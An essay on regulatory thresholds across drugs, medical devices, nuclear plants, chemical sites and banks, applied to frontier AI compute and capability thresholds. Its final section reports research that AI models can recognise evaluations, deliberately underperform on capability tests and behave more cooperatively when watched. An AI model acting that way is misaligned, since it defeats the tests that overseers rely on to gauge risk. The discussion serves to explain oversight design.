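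Reports are much better at revealing rare, distinctive harms than an increase in a common one. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when an elderly patient had a heart attack. A trial suggested this risk in 2000, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after another trial confirmed it. Doctors in the United States also have no general duty to report, so the FDA hears about only some of the harms that drugs cause.

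### Medical devices and the notified bodies

Medical devices range from bandages to pacemakers, so regulators sort them into classes and demand more outside review for the more dangerous ones.

| Example | Review before sale in the US | Review before sale in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic bandage | Class I: usually none | Class I: the manufacturer declares compliance itself |
| Infusion pump | Class II: the FDA compares it with a device already on the market | Class IIb: a notified body audits the manufacturer and checks technical documents |
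| Breast implant | Class III: the FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness | Class III: a notified body also examines the documents for that particular design |

The manufacturer of a typical Class II device must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing product, and often needs no new clinical trial. This saves time when little has changed, but small differences can accumulate over successive versions, as they did with the Boeing 737. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip through this process. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and data showed that roughly one in eight needed replacing within five years.

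In the EU, the outside reviewer is usually a private organisation called a notified body. A national authority designates and supervises it, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays its fee. A strict notified body may therefore lose business to a more lenient one, and experiments on auditors in other fields suggest that this kind of arrangement affects what they report.

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, shows how much such a reviewer can miss. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Its notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone. The auditors never tested the implants or examined the purchasing records, which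 could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it made.

Reports from outside exposed the fraud. Surgeons had noticed an unusual number of ruptures, and when the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, it found the industrial silicone. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

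The notified body's fee doesn't fully explain the failure. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and a government inspector who announced every visit might also have missed the silicone. Notified bodies' legal duties were also weak. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. An appeal court in Paris nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. When PIP wanted to sell a saline implant in the United States, an FDA inspection in 2000 had already found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice.

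The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation required unannounced audits at least once every five years and made notified bodies qualify again under stricter rules. Many didn't apply or took years to qualify. When the main provisions took effect in May 2021, a year late, only about 20 notified bodies could issue certificates under the new rules, compared with more than 50 under the old ones. By October 2022 they had received over 8,000 applications and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Manufacturers and hospitals warned that useful devices would disappear from the market. Because the EU had made review stricter before there were enough reviewers, in 2023 it let many devices approved under the old, discredited rules stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, while they waited for review.

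### Drug lag and user fees

Patients can also be harmed when a regulator is slow to approve a good drug. After the 1962 law, critics complained of a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached Europeans years before Americans. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for a fall of more than half in the number of new drugs introduced each year. The law was probably not the only cause, since introductions also fell in Britain, which had looser rules. But the delays were real. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines were first approved abroad, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

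That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay a fee with most applications, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to meet deadlines, usually six months for priority drugs and ten months for others. For entirely new drugs, the deadline is counted from the end of a 60-day initial check, so the waits are about eight and twelve months. The Chamber reports these as today's medians and adds that about 70% of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, but KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* also reports that waits fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

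Faster review removes only a small part of the delay, because human trials typically last five to ten years. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, estimates that bringing a drug through the whole process costs over $1.1 billion and argues that this expense prevents some drugs from being developed. Companies would spend some of that money even without a regulator, because they need to know whether their drugs work, but they would presumably run fewer and smaller trials.

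Company fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The conflict of interest is weaker than in the European device system, because a drug company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug and can't take the application to a competing regulator. In BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, the policy consultant Steven Grossman says the fee buys timely reviews but "does not buy yes". Companies do influence how fast the FDA works. The agency negotiates the fees and performance goals with them every five years, and Congress then has to renew the program, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026).

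### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in 2008 on whether the deadlines made reviews less careful. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning, against 3% of the others.

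The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted "four or five" of the warnings, but said that the FDA's records were missing many too. The published correction covered approvals from 1993 to 2005 and gave rates of 15% for 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% for 226 others. These rates correspond to roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could noticeably change the comparison.

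A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't prove that deadlines caused it. Reviewers may need longer for drugs with doubtful safety and so finish them near the deadline. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) tried to account for this by using a longer record and comparing similar drugs, and still found more safety problems after near-deadline approvals. They suspected that the final work on labels and risk controls suffered most. FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis had left out obvious differences between drugs and contained clear data errors. After correcting these, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

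Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates that have no legal force. About 15% of US approvals came in December, nearly twice the share of an average month, and approvals also rose at the end of each month. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. The December drugs did not appear to be more novel or harder to review, so difficult cases are a less likely explanation. Reports of harm also depend partly on how many people take a drug, which the researchers checked for in US data but couldn't measure perfectly.

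They estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't count the patients who benefited from earlier approval. Critics of the FDA have long argued that it is too cautious because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die waiting for a good one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials also face pressure to approve drugs quickly, because approvals are visible immediately while side effects may take years to appear. Both pressures seem plausible. Good evidence shows that officials bunch their decisions before deadlines, but the harm this causes is still disputed.

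### Shorter reviews since 2025

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut a review to one or two months for companies "aligned with U.S. national priorities". A team would study parts of the application in advance, then meet for a day to discuss it. The agency could take longer if the evidence was incomplete or ambiguous.

FDA staff told the Associated Press they didn't know who had the legal authority to approve these drugs, and some reviewers heard they could skip certain steps, according to The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*. The White House announced vouchers alongside companies' promises to cut prices. This threatens independence more than the user fee does, because the speed of a review could depend on a political bargain. But reviewers could still slow down, and the FDA delayed two of the reviews partly over safety concerns,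 including a patient's death.

The program lost momentum after Marty Makary, the commissioner who created it, resigned in May 2026. By November, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval, but Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA said work was continuing. Career scientists had reportedly taken back control of the timetables, and the nine remaining products might return to standard reviews, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). It will be hard to tell whether the short reviews were safe, because even if none of the 12 approved drugs ever has a serious problem, the true rate of such problems among drugs reviewed this way could still be above 20%.

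Makary also announced that the FDA would normally require only one main trial showing that a drug works. The standard had been two since the 1960s, though the agency had often made exceptions. The next user-fee agreement, due to reach Congress by January 15, 2027, is more cautious about speed. It would let the FDA extend a deadline once while a company fixes problems found in a factory inspection, and it would provide for an outside assessment of how the agency handles first reviews, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

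Makary had also wanted to loosen the review required before human trials. In April 2026 he said the FDA planned to "reduce and defer requirements" for the IND and reform the ethics boards, partly to keep the United States ahead of China in biotechnology. He left before announcing the details, according to Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil*.

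## How do nuclear, chemical and banking rules tighten oversight as danger grows?

Aviation and drug regulators do most of their checking before a product reaches the public. But a reactor, a chlorine storage site or a bank can become more dangerous years after it opens, as equipment wears out, stocks build up or loans go bad. Regulators therefore set thresholds that a company can cross at any time while operating, and respond with closer scrutiny or, in extreme cases, closure.

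### Nuclear power: four colors, five columns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. Since April 2000 it has used the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) to decide how much more attention each plant needs. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper by the agency's top staff official (King, 2026). The NRC also used to rely more on fines, which often came long after the violation and cost the company far less than the repairs (NRC, *ROP Framework*).

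Inspectors look for mistakes by the company that runs a nuclear plant. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) assigns each mistake a color based on how much it raised the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. The colors determine which of five columns the plant falls into, and the NRC's manual (2026) lists the response for each column.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Added risk of core damage per reactor-year | Response |
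|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green findings | Up to 1 in a million | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | White findings | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors review the company's analysis of what went wrong |
| 3 | One yellow finding | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The NRC also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | One red finding, or several yellow | Above 1 in 10,000 for a red | Broad inspection, outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, written commitments, possible shutdown |
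| 5 | The NRC loses confidence in the operator | No number | Shutdown order |

To calculate the added risk, analysts use a model of the plant that estimates how often various combinations of failures would damage the core. They compare the estimates with and without the fault, and multiply the difference by how long the fault lasted. Suppose a maintenance error disables a backup pump, raising the risk of core damage by 2 in 10,000 per year while the pump is out. If the fault lasts a day, the added risk is about 1 in 2 million and the finding is green. Ten days would make it white, a month yellow and a year red.

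The NRC aims to finish the calculation and settle the color of a serious finding within 255 days of identifying the problem. A company can appeal, but the finding counts against the plant in the meantime. Mistakes in security or emergency planning can't be assessed with a model of the reactor, so the NRC classifies many of them by fixed criteria.

Companies also report color-coded performance indicators every quarter. More than three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red, according to the NRC. The NRC drew the line between green and white where 95% of reactors were already doing better, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, while the higher lines mostly reflect risk. Some indicators have no yellow or red level because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk data. Inspectors check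 the numbers because the companies supply them, and willful misreporting is one of the few offenses for which the agency still generally uses fines.

The formula determines how much the NRC inspects a plant, but officials decide whether to close it. Even a red finding does not require a shutdown. In Column 4, the only mandatory regulatory action is a letter recording what the company has promised to fix, and the plant stays in that column until the company has kept those promises. Column 5 has no numerical threshold for entry. NRC managers who want a stricter or more lenient response than the prescribed one need approval from the agency's top staff official, who must inform the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the reasons. This is a good compromise because it leaves room for judgment but lets the public see when the NRC has been lenient.

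Few reactors get far up the scale. Five of the 95 US reactors were in Column 2 for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance Category For 2025*).

### The nuclear thresholds move

Until 2026, three white inputs in the same area of performance put a plant in Column 3 (NRC manual, 2024). The commissioners ended this rule in January 2026, according to Safford's memorandum *Staff Requirements* (2026). White findings now move a plant no further than Column 2, however many it collects. White findings that the company itself identifies no longer count, although the NRC still inspects the repairs. The NRC added both changes to its manual in May (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026).

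*Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) gives the reasons for the changes. Ignoring self-reported white findings gives companies a reason to look for faults before an emergency exposes them. That seems sensible, and it affects only about a fifth of white findings. Gavrilas also points out that no plant had reached Column 3 by having white findings added together since 2015, so changing that rule should make little practical difference.

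A rule that nobody triggers may be working as a deterrent, which weakens the second argument. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts reached Column 4 in 2015 on white inputs alone, but under the present rules it would have stayed in Column 2. Three separate white findings could also add as much risk as a yellow one. If each added 9 in a million to the risk of core damage, the total would be 27 in a million, enough for a single finding to be rated yellow.

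In March 2026 the commissioners went further and approved cuts to the baseline inspections that every plant receives. Together with other recent and proposed changes, these cuts reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). At a typical two-reactor site, inspection would fall from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250. A 2024 law had required the agency to make inspection more efficient, and a May 2025 presidential order had directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

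King argues that the cut is justified because reactors have become safer. Events that could have led toward core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have run at about half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. On average, there have been about 70% fewer white, yellow and red findings per year since 2015 than before. King acknowledges that some of the drop in findings came from changes to the thresholds for security findings.

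These are substantial improvements, but they happened under the heavier inspection program, so they can't show how plants will behave under a lighter one. Gavrilas also attributes 35% of the 84 findings above green from 2015 to 2024 to NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Yet the NRC is now consolidating inspections in the last two areas, and in April 2026 it voted to spend about half as much on security inspection, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

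NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in a press release that the changes "right-size our oversight program". Critics see a loss of independence. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, wrote that the inspection cuts allow more self-policing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), objected to the phasing out of NRC-led mock terrorist attacks, which tested each plant's guards every three years.

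The numerical thresholds between the colors have not changed, but the NRC now describes the findings in softer language. A yellow finding had "substantial" significance in the agency's 2015 edition and now has "moderate" significance. The NRC also changed the line between green findings and problems too minor to record, over a formal objection from within its staff. It expects to document fewer green findings as a result, which will make it harder to tell whether safety is declining. The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the combined effects. The NRC aims to finish it in December 2028, before reviewing its agreement with the industry's peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

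### Chemicals: tonnes on site

European chemical law bases oversight mainly on how much dangerous material a company keeps, rather than on how well the company has performed. The Seveso III directive, named after an Italian town where a factory accident released dioxin in 1976, sets two thresholds for each listed substance. For chlorine, they are 10 and 25 tonnes.

A site with at least 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also write a safety report, which the authorities examine, and prepare an internal emergency plan. Inspectors normally visit the larger sites every year and the smaller ones every three years, unless the authorities have set a different schedule after assessing the hazards. The authorities must prohibit a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

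A company can't escape by holding a little of everything. For substances with the same type of hazard, it divides the quantity of each by that substance's threshold and adds up the results. If a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of another toxic chemical with a threshold of 50 tonnes, the calculation is

6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1

Because the total is at least 1, the lower tier of duties applies.

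Like training compute, the quantity of a chemical is easy to check in advance but is only a crude measure of danger. A careful operator with 25 tonnes of chlorine must meet all of the directive's requirements, while a careless one with 9 tonnes and no other listed substances is not covered. The 10-tonne threshold is also not a natural cutoff. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies its own accident-prevention program to any process with 2,500 pounds of chlorine, a little over one tonne.

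Companies can avoid these thresholds by storing less. Regulators should often welcome this, because a leak from a smaller tank can poison fewer people. But it may not help if a factory uses as much chlorine as before and takes more frequent deliveries, since some of the danger then moves to the roads and the unloading bay.

Rules that apply only to listed substances also leave people unprotected from dangerous substances that aren't on the list. In 2013 a fire at a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The EPA's program covered the depot because of its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate wasn't on the list.

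### An accident that brings in an auditor

Companies in the EPA's program must audit their compliance every three years, and they may use their own staff. In 2017, after the explosion in West, Texas, the EPA issued a rule requiring an independent auditor following a reportable accident. The first Trump administration repealed this requirement in 2019, arguing that the agency could deal with bad performers through enforcement without burdening everyone else. The Biden administration restored it in 2024.

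The EPA's 2024 rule requires an outside audit after a single accident if it causes deaths, injuries or significant damage, or forces neighbors to evacuate or shelter. The EPA originally proposed requiring one in most cases only after a second accident within five years. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may not benefit from the result in any other way, and the people who conduct the audit may not take a job with the company for two years afterward. The company must respond to the findings within 90 days and send the report to its board's audit committee.

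Companies did not have to comply with the audit requirement until May 10, 2027. In March 2025, the Trump administration's EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule.

An accident, unlike the tonnage of chemicals a plant holds, is strong evidence that something is wrong at that particular plant. But a plant can go decades without a reportable release and then have a catastrophic one.

### Banking: why Congress took away discretion

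A bank's capital is roughly what it would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall on depositors or their insurer. In the United States, the main insurer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency.

In the 1980s hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, were insolvent or nearly so. Regulators often let them stay open, because closing them would have used up the insurance fund and meant admitting failure, while changes in property prices or interest rates might make them solvent again. Regulators also relaxed the capital requirements and accounting rules, and politicians pressed for patience. In 1987 five senators met regulators who were investigating Lincoln Savings, whose owner had contributed heavily to the senators' campaigns. Lincoln failed two years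 later.

Delay was expensive because the owners of an insolvent institution have little left to lose. They keep the gains if a risky bet succeeds, and the insurer pays if it fails. More than 1,000 savings and loans failed between 1986 and 1995. The cleanup cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a system that requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls. The worst of several capital ratios determines the bank's category. The table uses the simplest ratio, which compares capital with total assets.

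| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital, stop paying dividends and limit growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The supervisor must also impose a stronger measure, such as a sale of shares or new management |
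| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Normally goes into receivership within 90 days |

A bank with $10 billion in assets and $600 million in capital has a capital ratio of 6%. If it loses $250 million on bad loans, the ratio falls to 3.6% and the bank must submit a plan. If it loses another $200 million, the ratio falls to 1.6% and the supervisor has 90 days to put the bank into receivership, where the FDIC usually takes over and sells it or pays out the insured deposits. The supervisor can get more time if the FDIC agrees that another course would be better, but the exceptions narrow the longer the bank stays in this state.

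Prompt corrective action is meant to close a bank while it still has a little capital, so that the insurer loses nothing. This mostly hasn't worked. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the bank failures that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

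The GAO explained that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's capital falls only when the bank admits that its loans have gone bad, and by then other signs, such as poor earnings, have usually been visible for some time. Supervisors told the GAO that the system still encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. An earlier study by the economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques also found that banks increased their capital after the 1991 law without taking more credit risk to compensate.

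Supervisors can also tamper with the measurement. Congress had removed US bank supervisors' discretion over how to respond to a bank's capital level, but had left them discretion over how to measure it. In May 2008 the California lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Its supervisor let it count the money as if it had arrived before the end of March, so IndyMac could report that it was "well capitalised" and keep taking brokered deposits. It failed that July, costing the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion.

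### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

Banks also face stricter supervision once they reach a certain size. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. Banks above it had to meet tougher standards, including regular stress tests, which estimate their losses in an imagined crisis.

Medium-sized banks complained that Congress was treating them like Wall Street giants. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, saying that banks like his did not endanger the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion in assets, with votes from both parties. Congress let the Federal Reserve apply tougher standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed chose fairly light ones for most of them.

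SVB's assets then tripled in two years, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. It held deposits for technology startups, mostly above the insurance limit, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. These lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

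SVB never triggered prompt corrective action because it was officially well capitalised. At the end of 2022, the bonds it said it would hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts. The rules didn't require SVB to subtract this loss from its capital, even though the loss nearly equalled its entire capital of about $16 billion.

In April 2023 the Fed published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed SVB's managers first. He also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and had not made it fix those they identified. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Barr also blamed the lighter standards that followed the 2018 law and a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. Staff described pressure to reduce the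 burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The review estimated that under the earlier rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

Others argued that the supervisors already had the powers they needed. Supervisors can order a bank of any size to stop an unsafe practice, and the 31 findings show that the Fed knew about many of the weaknesses. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, agreed with some of the criticism of supervisors but dismissed most of the review as a justification of Democrats' long-held priorities. The stricter rules might not have saved the bank. The Fed's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. Ordinary liquidity requirements also do not prepare a bank to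 lose most of its deposits in two days.

The critics are right that the Fed had powers it failed to use, and I would put more weight on that failure than on any missing rule. But the higher threshold still mattered, because it affected how closely the Fed looked at SVB and how soon. SVB moved to the Fed's large-bank supervisors only in 2021, after most of its growth, and they didn't issue their first ratings until August 2022. It remains uncertain how far the 2018 law caused the timidity that Barr described, since the evidence comes largely from interviews with staff.

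### Who can move the line

Dividing a regime into steps should give companies less reason to fight over each boundary. When a reactor moves from white to yellow, its owner faces more inspections and an embarrassing public meeting, but keeps its license. IndyMac's case is a reason not to rely on this effect. The bank needed help to stay above even the mildest boundary in the banking system, because falling below it would have meant losing brokered deposits, which would have hurt it badly.

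Automatic consequences are most useful where officials have a strong motive to wait, as the savings and loan regulators did. But they depend on the measurement that triggers them, and a bank's capital can look healthy until very late in its decline. The NRC measures danger better, though slowly, and leaves the most drastic step to officials' judgment, so its system depends more on the agency's willingness to confront a plant's owner.

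It also matters who can change a threshold. The EPA adopted, repealed and restored its audit rule within eight years as administrations changed. The NRC's commissioners could alter the columns by a vote. Congress wrote the 2% floor for banks into law, and it has survived since 1991, but the $50 billion threshold, also set by law, lasted only eight years. Part of the reason may be that a bank with 2% capital is close to failing and has few political allies, whereas a size threshold applies to healthy, growing companies that can afford lobbyists. The revenue thresholds in new AI laws apply to the same sort of company.

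Lawmakers sometimes raise a threshold for good reasons rather than because of lobbying. Inflation and economic growth push more banks over a fixed dollar threshold every year. Some of the banks that Congress released in 2018 were barely above $50 billion and had simple businesses. A regulator that never revised its thresholds would eventually spend much of its time on companies that pose little danger.

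## What could serve as the threshold for frontier AI, and when should it be tested?

Regulators of frontier AI have no measure as good as the weight of chlorine at a chemical plant or the amount of capital at a bank. The candidates are training compute, measured capability, estimated risk, the developer's size and incidents. Compute and size are best suited to deciding which developers to watch, and capability to deciding how much protection a model needs. When to check matters as much as what to measure, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

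### Training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. Active parameters are those it uses for each token, which in many large models are a small share of the total. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

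6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 4.5 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than half of Illinois's 10²⁶. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but the model would not trigger Illinois's audit requirement, whatever the developer's revenue. The same model would have to be trained on about 33 trillion tokens to reach the Illinois threshold.

The total also depends on how much of the later training counts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Adding 14% would bring the example's total to only 5.1 × 10²⁵. Developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pre-training.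 If the developer in the example did the same, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, just short of the Illinois threshold.

Later training can also improve a model far more than its share of compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. With a gain of that size, the example model would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

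Better algorithms weaken the proxy too, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses a threefold improvement per year as an illustration, which is close to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations after one year. After two years, the developer would need only 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold.

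Small developers may not benefit this much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the algorithmic improvements made between 2012 and 2023 and found that most of the gain came from a few changes that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If that remains true, dangerous capabilities will take longer to spread to developers with little compute.

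Small developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. Counting only the compute used to train the smaller model would leave out the compute used to train R1.

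Finally, developers and users can improve a finished model's performance without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. A model that is harmless when it answers in one step may be dangerous when many copies of it work together as agents for days.

Not all of these weaknesses are reasons to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper compute and better algorithms will bring more small developers above any fixed threshold, and they say regulators should raise it if models trained with that much compute turn out to pose little risk. Compute can still serve as a filter, but regulators shouldn't assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

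OpenAI has proposed basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Unlike compute, perplexity reflects algorithmic gains in pre-training. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

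### How companies word their capability thresholds

A capability threshold avoids many of these problems because it applies regardless of how the model acquired the capability. The table summarizes five thresholds from Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A "zero-day exploit" is a way of attacking software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the company plans |
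|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential, and to use them | Block dangerous requests, control access, protect the model from theft |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend these protections to more uses |
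| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Log and analyze all critical development work, publish risk reports |
| OpenAI, High cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Put safeguards in place before release and before large-scale internal use |
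| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Develop zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Some of Anthropic's wording is fairly precise. The novel weapons are ones with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19, and the well-funded team, which might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, would otherwise need hundreds of experts. The threshold for the speed of AI progress is a doubling of the rate, compared both with what Anthropic would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. If a year of normal progress were equivalent to multiplying compute by 9, a year at double that rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81, because it would contain two years of normal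 progress.

OpenAI's corresponding threshold is a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, or a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The two companies could therefore judge the same speed-up differently, and a regulator that relied on their thresholds would hold them to different standards.

Other wording leaves more to judgment. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Everyone is supposed to know beforehand what will set off a trigger, but here the companies have described their thresholds in advance without settling how to test for them.

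Crossing one of these thresholds seldom guarantees that an outsider will examine the model. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide what to do. OpenAI promises independent evaluation only if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an external review of its risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Company officials or trustees decide whether both conditions apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board, may also request a review. Crossing a weapons threshold does not by itself trigger an external review.

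### Why capability is hard to measure

A model may score below a threshold only because the testers did not bring out its full capabilities. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, at their highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better method. One round of testing can therefore show that a model is above a threshold, but not that it will stay below it.

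The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may deliberately underperform on a capability test or act more cooperatively than it would in real use. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of such awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed the awareness and decreased when they induced it, which is good evidence that recognising a test can change the result. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either overcome deliberate underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

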